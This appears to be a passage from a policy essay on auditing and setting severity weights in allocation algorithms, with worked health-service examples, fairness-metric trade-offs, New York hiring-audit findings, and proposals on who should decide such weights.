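Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts look for a deterministic link between a proxy and a protected trait, not a strong correlation. They use a well-known US census dataset to show that the two can differ. The mutual information between a person's sex and their relationship to the head of the household is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" are men, and that category is almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. All 23 people born in Laos are listed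 as Asian or Pacific Islander, yet a court would be less likely to find a link there, because the EU court has held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

On this analysis, using cost as a target would be indirect racial discrimination, because many White patients also have low costs for their level of illness. The hospital could try to justify it, but if its aim was to find the sickest patients, it would struggle to explain why it had not used a target that found them better and excluded fewer Black patients. The five-year limit on the liver score would also be indirect discrimination, because it disadvantages anyone who can survive for several years without a transplant, whatever their age.

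The weight for wheelchair use is the strongest candidate for direct discrimination, but the result could depend on the questionnaire, because someone with a broken leg may give the same answer about mobility as someone who has never been able to walk. Some people with a low weight would then not be disabled, so the weight would not meet the British test, which requires an exact correspondence with disability. The EU court takes a looser approach and might still find a link. Britain's Equality Act also separately prohibits treating disabled people unfavorably because of something that results from their disability. That claim needs no exact correspondence, but the health service could defend the weight as proportionate.

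Weerts and colleagues caution that their two conditions do not cover every form of direct discrimination and that courts have been inconsistent. Protection also varies by setting. The EU directive that covers disability and age applies to employment, so a patient challenging a hospital's severity weights on either ground would have to rely mainly on national law.

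## Testing a severity model for hidden priorities

A patient who wants to challenge a hospital's severity weights has to find out what those weights do. An auditor can do this by changing one part of the model at a time and recording which decisions change:

1. Write down the objective, every severity weight and every outcome that the model leaves out.
2. Replace all the weights with a constant and count how many decisions change.
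3. Replace the weights with ratings from the people who would suffer each harm.
4. Swap the target variable for another measure of the same thing.
5. Shorten and lengthen the period over which the model counts harm.
6. Change only the protected trait in pairs of otherwise identical cases.
7. Compare groups on the outcome that matters to them, instead of on the model's own measure.

Replacing the weights, whether with a constant or with other people's ratings, is called a weight-substitution test.

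### Six services and a budget for three

Suppose a health service can afford three of six services, which all cost the same. A program scores each one:

Score = referrals × severity weight × years of benefit (up to five)

The program measures need by referrals. The weights come from a survey that asked the general public how bad a year without each service would be for someone who needed it. The program has no data on anyone's age, sex, race or disability. It also leaves out the last two columns of this table and any years of benefit after the fifth.

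| Service | Main users | Referrals | Public's weight | Years of benefit | Users' own rating | People in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-pain physiotherapy | working-age adults | 400 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.16 | 420 |
| Falls clinic | older people | 250 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.28 | 260 |
| Migraine clinic | women | 350 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.22 | 360 |
| Sickle-cell pain clinic | Black patients | 120 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.45 | 240 |
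| Children's speech therapy | children | 180 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Wheelchair repair | wheelchair users | 380 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.30 | 400 |

The next table gives each service's score, with its rank in brackets. Bold type marks the three services that get money.

| Service | Original | Constant weight of 0.20 | Users' own ratings | Need instead of referrals | Twenty-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
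| Back-pain physiotherapy | **400 (1)** | **400 (1)** | 320 (4) | **420 (2)** | **800 (2)** |
| Falls clinic | **375 (2)** | 250 (4) | **350 (3)** | **390 (3)** | 450 (5) |
| Migraine clinic | **350 (3)** | **350 (3)** | **385 (2)** | 360 (4) | **560 (3)** |
| Sickle-cell pain clinic | 300 (4) | 120 (6) | 270 (5) | **600 (1)** | 480 (4) |
| Children's speech therapy | 270 (5) | 180 (5) | 225 (6) | 300 (5) | **1,080 (1)** |
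| Wheelchair repair | 190 (6) | **380 (2)** | **570 (1)** | 200 (6) | 190 (6) |
| Who gains | | wheelchair users | wheelchair users | Black patients | children |
| Who loses | | older people | adults with back pain | women | older people |

Each change gives one of the three places to a different service, so an auditor who ran only one of these tests would find one hidden priority and miss the others.

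Wheelchair repair has the second-highest number of referrals, so replacing every weight with the same constant shows that its original weight put it last. But the constant also removes reasonable judgments, as did the one federal officials used to test Oregon's list in 1992. The sickle-cell clinic falls to last place because its patients' severe pain now gets the same weight as an aching back.

Users' own ratings keep the differences in severity, but they may be biased. People who have adapted to their condition may understate its severity, as critics of patients' QALY ratings point out, and others may exaggerate because they want the money. Young children cannot answer the survey, so the speech therapy rating would have to come from their parents.

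Replacing referrals with need as the measure doubles the count for the sickle-cell clinic, because half the people who need the clinic never got a referral. Researchers who studied the hospital algorithm found something similar when they retrained it to predict illness instead of cost. However, the test is only as accurate as the replacement measure. An audit that uses a household survey to measure need, for example, would miss people who live in care homes.

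Auditors should try more than one time horizon. At eight years, the falls clinic loses its place to the sickle-cell clinic, which scores 480 to the falls clinic's 450. At twenty years, speech therapy takes that place instead.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss combined effects. The falls clinic keeps its place if the auditor uses only the users' ratings or only the figures for need. If the auditor makes both changes, the clinic drops to fourth with a score of 364, behind wheelchair repair (600), the sickle-cell clinic (540) and the migraine clinic (396).

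None of these tests can reveal a service that is missing from the list. If deaf patients need interpreters and the program doesn't list interpreting, that need has a weight of zero in every column. The audit therefore has to begin by recording what the model leaves out.

### Matched pairs and real outcomes

An auditor using matched pairs would find nothing in this example. Changing the race or age on a migraine patient's referral would never change the score. That result would be correct, because the program treats any two migraine patients alike. But the auditor could not build a matched pair for wheelchair repair, because only wheelchair users need it. When a weight applies to a condition that only one group has, no one in another group is otherwise identical. Matched pairs work better for a language model that reads a patient's whole file and might score it differently because of the word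 "Black" or "woman".

Comparing the groups' outcomes can reveal what matched pairs miss. Suppose every sickle-cell patient is Black, and for each of the other services, one in ten of the people who are referred to it or need it is Black. The three original services treat everyone referred to them.

| Patients who get treatment | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of referrals | 100 / 276 = 36% | 900 / 1,404 = 64% |
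| As a share of people in need | 100 / 404 = 25% | 900 / 1,476 = 61% |

The gap is 28 percentage points by the program's own measure and 36 by the one that matters to patients.

A change that makes predictions fairer may do little for patients. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. Getting a prompt urine sample from a child this young requires a catheter, so the calculator recommends taking a sample only if the risk is at least 2%. The original version used race as an input. A 2022 version replaced race with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever, and came closer to detecting the same share of infections in Black children as in other children.

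The researchers then modeled what would happen next, including antibiotics and resistant infections, and calculated each group's expected utility. The average was about 0.95 and barely changed between the two versions. The gap between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The overall number of catheter recommendations also stayed about the same, but the new version changed the recommendation for 77 of 292 children. It added a recommendation for 35 of them and removed one for 42. Among Black children, it added 27 and removed 7. An auditor should therefore count how many individual decisions change, because comparing totals would have hidden most of them.

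The study included so few children that it is weak evidence that outcomes stayed as unequal as before. Anderson and colleagues also derived their utilities from what insurers or patients would pay for each course of events, so a child's pain counted only if it added to that payment. An audit of outcomes also needs severity weights, and those weights need testing too.

### Models with no written weights

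Many models have no table of weights to replace, so an auditor has to infer the weights from the model's choices. This usually gives a range instead of a single number. Suppose the health service had kept its weight for wheelchair repair secret. From its decision to leave out wheelchair repair, an auditor could infer only that the weight was below about 0.18, where wheelchair repair would tie with the migraine clinic. More decisions, with different numbers of referrals, would narrow the range.

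To infer a weight, an auditor also needs to know how much each group would benefit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method for this and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that gave aid to poor households. They used experimental data to estimate how much different households gained in consumption, child health and schooling. They then looked for the weights that best explained how the program had ranked households, using this formula:

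Value of helping household i = μᵢ × (gain in consumption + λ₁ × gain in health + λ₂ × gain in schooling + C)

Here μᵢ is the weight on the household, λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on health and schooling relative to consumption, and C is the value of giving the aid even if it has no measurable effect.

Indigenous households were more likely to get the aid, but they also benefited much more from it, and the weight fitted to the ranking was 11.7% lower for them than for other households. For example, if an Indigenous household would gain 3 units from the aid and another household would gain 2, an agency that ranks them equally values each unit of the Indigenous household's gain two-thirds as much as the other's. Comparing only how often each group received aid would wrongly suggest that the ranking favored Indigenous households.

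The method also lets auditors test other objectives. A program aimed only at improving schooling should have put richer households first, and one aimed only at improving health should have put Indigenous households first.

The inferred weights depend on what the analyst includes, because the method assumes that any outcome left out of the formula has no value. If an official favored one race and the analyst left race out, the results might instead show a preference for a certain level of income, making the inferred weight on income a proxy for race. The method also needs experimental data on both the people the program helped and those it rejected, which few auditors have. It is harder still to apply to language models, because their exchange rates between lives can change with the wording of the question.

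### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Auditors often compare how accurate a model is for different groups. But accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a model usually cannot be equally accurate for two groups on every measure.

COMPAS is a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica correctly found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races.

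Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict was unavoidable, using an equation that holds within any group:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The base rate, p, is the share of the group that has the outcome the model predicts. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the model's flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, the equation implies that their false positive rates also differ.

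For example, suppose a model flags patients who need urgent care in two groups of 100:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need urgent care | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Share of urgent cases missed | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 20 = 20% |
| Share of non-urgent patients flagged | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

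The hospital could raise the last figure for Group 2 to 20% by wrongly flagging 12 more patients in that group. But then only 16 of the group's 32 flags, or 50%, would be correct, compared with 80% in Group 1.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's high-risk labels were correct equally often for both groups, and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

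Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in either group who get a score of 30%, 30% have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
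- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A model can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these special cases. The result also applies to human judges.

Failing one fairness test is weak evidence of bias, since any imperfect model will fail some test when base rates differ between groups. Passing one is weak evidence of fairness, because a developer can choose a test the model passes. The auditor should therefore choose a test before seeing the results, based on how each kind of mistake affects people. If a flag brings extra care, the worst mistake is probably missing someone who needs it, so the auditor should compare false negative rates. If a flag leads to a longer prison sentence or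 the removal of a child, false positives matter more.

That choice is a judgment about severity. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A court that accepted the lowest estimate would act when the risk of reoffending was above 28%, while one that used a ratio of 15 would act when it was above about 6%.

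The recorded outcomes may also be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as a future arrest, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Some of the difference in base rates could therefore come from how recidivism is measured. The proofs still hold, but an auditor can learn less by comparing error rates.

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, recommend choosing a fairness measure based on how the outcomes were recorded. If the records accurately reflect patients' health, auditors can compare the model's accuracy across groups. If the records reflect unequal access to care, auditors should use measures that do not treat them as the truth, such as the share of each group that the model selects. However, when one group really is sicker, a perfectly accurate model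 will select more of its members and fail a test that requires equal shares.

### How auditors work in practice

Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures for clinical models, and 48 of them take the recorded outcomes as correct. Only one, called subgroup net benefit, measures whether the model leads to useful decisions:

Net benefit = sensitivity × p − false positive rate × (1 − p) × w

Sensitivity is the share of true cases the model finds, and w is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a true case. If doctors act once the risk reaches 10%, w is 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth. The measure closest to patients' interests therefore contains a severity weight.

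Clinical researchers often skip fairness measures. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that none of 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19 evaluated one.

Other fields have the same gap between what researchers measure and what people experience. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, mostly published by 2023. Almost half of the measures concerned fairness, and 88% of those assessed the model or its output. Of all the measures, 27% had a criterion for judging the result. The researchers found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users suffered.

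Hiring is one of the few areas where a law requires audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit comparing selection rates by race and sex. The audit must include an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city doesn't set a minimum ratio.

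In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 of these audits they could find. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Some of the audits could reveal very little about real applicants. For example, one auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function.

Missing data was a wider problem, since 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Suppose a program selects 50% of non-disabled applicants and 40 of the 100 who report a disability, for a ratio of 0.8. If 50 more applicants left the question blank and all of them were disabled, the selection rate for disabled people could be from 40/150 to 90/150, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues used this kind of calculation and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that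 applicants with missing data resembled the others.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that demographic data has gaps because some institutions never collect it, some people decline to give it, and some records are inconsistent. Xiang explains in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that developers also avoid collecting data on protected traits because using it might expose them to claims of discrimination. But without the data, they cannot check whether their models discriminate.

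Even with complete data, auditors can miss a disparity if they look at one trait at a time. If four groups are the same size and a program selects 30% of Black women and white men but 70% of Black men and white women, the selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

New York's law does not require results for disability or age, and auditors may leave out any group making up less than 2% of the data. An audit of the six health services under these rules would not mention wheelchair users. Enforcement has also been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

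*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* points out that most prominent audits concern high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection, so bias in everyday tasks gets less attention.

Audits of the same models can also disagree. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of gender bias on ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests detected bias, but they agreed no better than chance about which models were most biased, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The other two tests found almost no bias, because the models had learned to answer "unknown" or "equal" to direct questions about stereotypes.

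The direction of the bias depended on the test's format. When the models had to choose between equally good candidates, they mostly favored women, but when they wrote freely, they tended to follow traditional stereotypes. A company could correct a bias on one test and worsen the results on another. The study compared only eight tests across nine models (Claude Sonnet 4 refused one test), so it could not rule out weak agreement between the tests' rankings. Its findings are still a good reason not to buy the model with the best score on a single audit.

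### The limit of an audit

The audit of the six services shows that wheelchair repair would get money if its weight were above 0.18, but not whether the public's figure of 0.10 is too low. Better data and more tests would not settle that. The sickle-cell clinic's score also depends heavily on its weight, yet few people would call that weight a mistake.

A weight can also be wrong without changing a decision. Wheelchair repair gets no money whether its weight is 0.15 or zero, although a zero would mean that being stranded at home does not matter. An audit can show which decisions depend on a weight, but no test of the program can show whether the weight is wrong, because that depends on how bad a year without a working wheelchair is compared with a year of untreated migraine.

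## Who should set the weights, and on what grounds

An audit can show what a severity weight does, but someone still has to set it. That could be the general public, people who live with the condition, experts, an elected body or the model's developers. *Who decides who goes first?*, a paper on rationing health care, argues that the choice of decision-maker should depend on who can decide fairly and legitimately.

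### Five candidates

The public pays for a public health service, and anyone may come to need it. Most people have no special stake in how wheelchair use or migraines are weighted, so they can compare the two more impartially than either group of patients could. But they have to imagine conditions they have never had, and surveys rarely give them time to do it well. Oregon's telephone questionnaire had 77 items, including 31 imaginary states of health to score. The political scientist Jack Nagel, in *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions* (1992), found it hard to believe that anyone could give it consistent, considered answers.

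People who live with a condition know much more about it than others do, which is a strong reason to trust a wheelchair user's account of a year without a working wheelchair. However, they may have a financial interest in the rating, and their knowledge rarely extends to other conditions. If wheelchair users and migraine patients each rate only their own condition, nobody has compared the two.

Experts are best at predicting consequences. A kidney specialist can estimate how long two patients will survive, but medical training does not determine how much weight a young parent's survival should get relative to an older person's. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which ethicists, health professionals and the public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. It also cites a study in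 which kidney specialists wanted to leave the social side of these decisions to policymakers.

Even when experts supply the judgments, someone else may set the weights. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate how likely each AI risk was to cause harm at each of five levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of such estimates, numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and averages them. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3. So does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. Under the survey's definitions, substantial harm can mean one casualty and catastrophic harm can mean a million deaths. The equal scores result from how the chart's designers numbered the levels, since the experts never said that the two risks were equally severe.

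Voters can remove an elected body, and legislatures exist to combine debate with representation. But small or poor groups have little influence over them. Nagel quotes then-Senator Al Gore as saying that Oregon's plan preyed on people's "limited political clout". Politicians also have reasons to avoid such decisions. Oregon's legislature, for example, barred itself from changing the order of the list.

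Developers understand what a weight does inside the model and can correct a mistake quickly. They also have to enter some number before the system will run. But nobody chose them to rank other people's losses, and a low weight may save their customers money.

None of the five has both the knowledge and the authority to set the weights alone. It would make more sense for experts to estimate what will happen, for people with each condition to describe what living with it is like, and for a representative body to compare the conditions.

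### Adaptation

People with a disability often rate their lives more highly than others expect. They may have learned new skills, found equipment that works and come to care more about things the disability does not affect, in which case the high rating is correct. Or they may have lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances, as a prisoner might become content with a slightly larger cell. Philosophers call such wants "adaptive preferences". Some people may also read the scale differently, answering "80 out of 100" to mean 80 for someone in their position.

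Researchers cannot tell from the rating alone which explanation is right. They can ask concrete questions, such as how often people leave the house, see friends or are in pain, because the answers depend less on what people hope for. They can also ask people whose treatment or equipment has recently improved. If many of them say they had not realized how restricted they were, their earlier ratings probably reflected low expectations, although hindsight can mislead too.

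Adaptation makes a condition seem milder, so it cannot explain why patients would rate a harm as worse than the public does. In the six-services example, wheelchair users rated a year without repairs at 0.30 and the public rated it at 0.10. If the users had lowered their hopes, the true figure would be above 0.30 and the case for paying for repairs would be stronger.

The objection also matters more for some decisions than for others. Someone who is content because they expect little still wants to live, so low expectations are a poor reason to discount the value of saving their life. Low expectations are a better reason for caution when a health service uses patients' ratings to decide whether to offer a treatment, because people who expect little may not ask for much. But everyone's hopes depend partly on what they are used to, so a health service that doubted only disabled people's ratings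 would need to explain why.

### Unstable judgments about who should get a kidney

A severity model needs fixed numbers, but people's views about allocation are often unsettled. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants disagreed about which facts mattered and how to combine them. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For example, a person might care whether a patient has children but not how many, which no fixed weight per child would capture.

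Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. The paper cites earlier studies in which people sometimes answered the same question differently at different times. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the interviews are a good reason not to treat one quick answer as a settled view.

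If people change their answers because they have heard a good argument, the later answers are better evidence of what they value, but if the changes are random, neither set is good evidence. An organization that collects ratings could let people discuss the question first, then ask it again a few weeks later to see whether their answers last.

### Nagel's plan for paid, randomly chosen assemblies

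Nagel argued that public consultations tend to be thoughtful or representative, but not both. The more time a process demands of volunteers, the fewer take part, and those who do are usually better educated or have a special interest. Oregon's 47 community meetings gave people two hours to learn about and discuss health priorities. Over a third of those who came had incomes of $50,000 or more, and only 9.4% were uninsured, although the plan was meant to cover the uninsured. The telephone survey reached a more representative group but gave them no chance to deliberate.

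Nagel's remedy was to choose people at random and pay them. He drew on Robert Dahl's proposal for a panel of about 1,000 citizens who would study an issue for up to a year, and James Fishkin's for a long weekend of debate among about 600. For Oregon, Nagel thought a day or less would be enough. Members would hear a briefing, discuss the issues and then answer the survey's questions without hurrying. He suggested this might cost about as much as the meetings and the survey had, but he gave no budget.

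Nagel also proposed separate, paid focus groups of eight to twelve people whom the decision would affect most, because poorer people have less influence in mixed groups. These groups would raise concerns at the start, answer the same rating questions as the larger assembly, and respond to the finished list. Apparently nobody had asked Medicaid recipients whether they preferred Oregon's plan to their existing coverage.

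Small groups also need this separate hearing because a random assembly would include few of their members. If 1% of the population use wheelchairs, an assembly of 600 would include about six wheelchair users, and most discussion tables of ten would have none.

The proposal does not specify how to combine the groups' ratings when they disagree. Suppose an assembly of 600 rates the lack of wheelchair repair at 0.10 and a focus group of 12 wheelchair users rates it at 0.30. Weighting the two groups equally gives 0.20, which is enough to get repairs funded, but weighting every person equally gives about 0.104, which is too low. Someone would have to choose between these averages and justify the choice.

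### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a framework for decisions like this, called accountability for reasonableness. Its premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out four conditions:

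1. **Relevance:** the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant.
2. **Publicity:** the public can find out both the decision and the reasons for it.
3. **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and the organization can change it.
4. **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation ensures that the organization meets the other conditions.

Suppose the developer of the six-service program publishes its weights online but accepts no appeals. The developer meets only part of the publicity condition, because it publishes the weights without the reasons for them. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* adds that leaders must actively bring decisions to all parts of the public, which a web page is unlikely to do.

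Whether the developer meets the relevance condition depends on its reasons. Fair-minded people could consider "The public pays, so the public should choose" relevant even if they disagreed with it. "This survey was the cheapest" is a much weaker reason. The developer may also miss relevant reasons if it consults too few people. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* concluded that expert panels setting priorities for reducing waiting times in Ontario had only partly met this condition, because without the public involved, no one could know whether the experts' reasons matched the public's.

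The developer fails the appeals condition. A wheelchair user who discovered that the survey never mentioned being unable to leave the house would have nowhere to send this evidence. An appeals process that only checked individual scores would not help, because the program applied its formula correctly. Users need a way to challenge the weight itself. The developer also fails the enforcement condition unless a regulator, a contract or an industry body can hold it to its promises.

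Publishing the weights still lets outsiders recalculate the ranking, as federal officials and congressional analysts did with Oregon's. Courts can also strengthen enforcement. *From Wednesbury Unreasonableness to Accountability for Reasonableness* (2017) argues that judges who examined decisions in Britain's National Health Service more closely pushed health authorities to make better-informed decisions and take fair procedure more seriously.

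The framework's main limitation is that a weight of either 0.10 or 0.30 could satisfy it. Badano (2018), who criticizes the framework, explains that Daniels considers an allocation just if a fair process produced it. Daniels's relevance condition, as Badano quotes it, requires an explanation of how an organization provides "value for money" in meeting varied needs. Under that wording, a QALY total could easily count as a relevant reason, so the condition may not exclude the weights that disabled people object to most. The health service would still have to defend those weights in public.

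### Severity grades in human-rights impact assessments

Some impact assessments ask a system's developers to grade the severity of its possible harms. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, proposed one to the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU. Developers would first calculate a risk score for each harm:

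Risk score = gravity (1 to 4) + people affected (0.5 to 2) + likelihood (1 to 4)

Gravity runs from minor harm to catastrophic harm, which includes death. A system gets 0.5 points if it affects up to 10,000 people, 1 point for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million, and 2 for more than a million.

These points imply exchange rates between the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the number of people a system affects. A catastrophic harm from a system that affects 10,000 people scores the same as an equally likely "critical" harm, one grade lower, from a system that affects a million. A system that affects ten people gets the same points for scale as one that affects 10,000. A very likely minor harm from a system that affects more than a million people scores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, or "high" risk, while an unlikely catastrophic harm from a system that affects 10,000 scores only 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5,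 or "moderate".

Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that human rights have no set order of importance, and intended the score only to guide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. Later, developers and affected people would grade the harms again and compare their answers. They would also consider whether some groups could suffer a harm "more acutely or seriously than others". That question improves on a single average because it prompts assessors to think about the resident who cannot use the stairs.

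The Council of Europe committee dropped the scoring formula from the version it adopted in November 2024, the *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). In an undated draft, the committee's secretariat had promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying significant risks. The adopted version keeps the question about who could suffer more acutely. It describes severity in terms of how serious, widespread and reversible a harm is, but gives no numerical grades. Public authorities or the AI project teams decide whether and how to combine these factors.

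The committee adopted supporting lists of risk factors a year later, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) now contains both parts, neither of which is binding. The guidance supports a treaty with 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

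Dropping the formula removed some false precision, but in many cases it also let developers choose the weights again. A team could pick whichever method rated its system as low-risk, and the guidance does not require the team to publish that method or defend it to outsiders.

### Three policies compared

Governments could forbid certain weights, or allow weights if developers publish their reasons and search for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning other models or weights that serve the same aim and disadvantage a protected group less. Or they could constrain the objective so that every life counts equally. The table applies these policies to three problems from earlier cases.

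| Problem | Forbid discounting disabled people's lives | Require reasons and a search for alternatives | Count every life equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs give less value to saving disabled patients | solves it | may solve it | solves it |
| A hospital ranks patients' needs by cost | no effect | should reveal a better target | no effect |
| A low weight puts wheelchair repair last | no effect | gives users reasons to contest | no effect |

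Banning a weight is the easiest policy to enforce, because a patient only has to show that a hospital used it. But a ban removes information, some of which helps the people it is meant to protect. For example, leaving age out of a car's injury estimates can endanger older pedestrians. In Oregon, QALYs had mostly supported wider coverage shortly before the state banned them.

Requiring reasons and a search for alternatives covers far more cases, but it takes staff time, demographic data and someone able to judge the results. The search works well when the alternatives can be checked independently. For example, researchers could compare the hospital algorithm's possible targets by how well each one found sick patients. Severity weights can't be checked this way, because judging whether another set reduces harm equally well already requires choosing weights.

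An alternative can also help one protected group while harming another. Measuring need instead of referrals moved money from the migraine clinic, whose patients are mostly women, to the sickle-cell clinic, whose patients are Black. The legal test is whether an unequal effect is justified, but that doesn't give a developer a way to decide which of these groups should lose funding.

Counting every life equally can mean losing many years of life. Suppose one program would save 100 people who would each live two more years, and another would save 90 people who would each live 30 more. Counting lives favors the first program, which gains 200 years instead of 2,700. Counting every year equally, as equal-value measures for drugs do, avoids this loss but disadvantages people with fewer years left. Neither rule can be used to compare a broken hip with a migraine, so a developer would still need weights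 for nonfatal harms.

Critics also argue that bans replace stated weights with unstated judgment. Oregon's experience partly supports this. After federal officials rejected the telephone survey, the commissioners adjusted about three-quarters of the new list by hand. But they had also made adjustments by hand while the survey was in use, moving 40% of the treatments by at least 50 places, according to Nagel. The unstated judgments therefore predated the rejection. The rejection did remove the published numbers that outsiders could test, and nobody could test the commissioners' sense of what was reasonable in the same way.

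A government can reduce this danger by requiring a written reason for every adjustment and having auditors infer the weights from the decisions. It can also keep the ban narrow. If a rule forbids discounting the value of saving disabled people's lives, programs can still count their years like anyone else's. But a ban on weighing the loss of a wheelchair would leave no workable alternative, because a program that gives the loss no weight treats it as harmless. For harms like these, published reasons and a right to challenge the weight are the better policy, though they are slower and more expensive.
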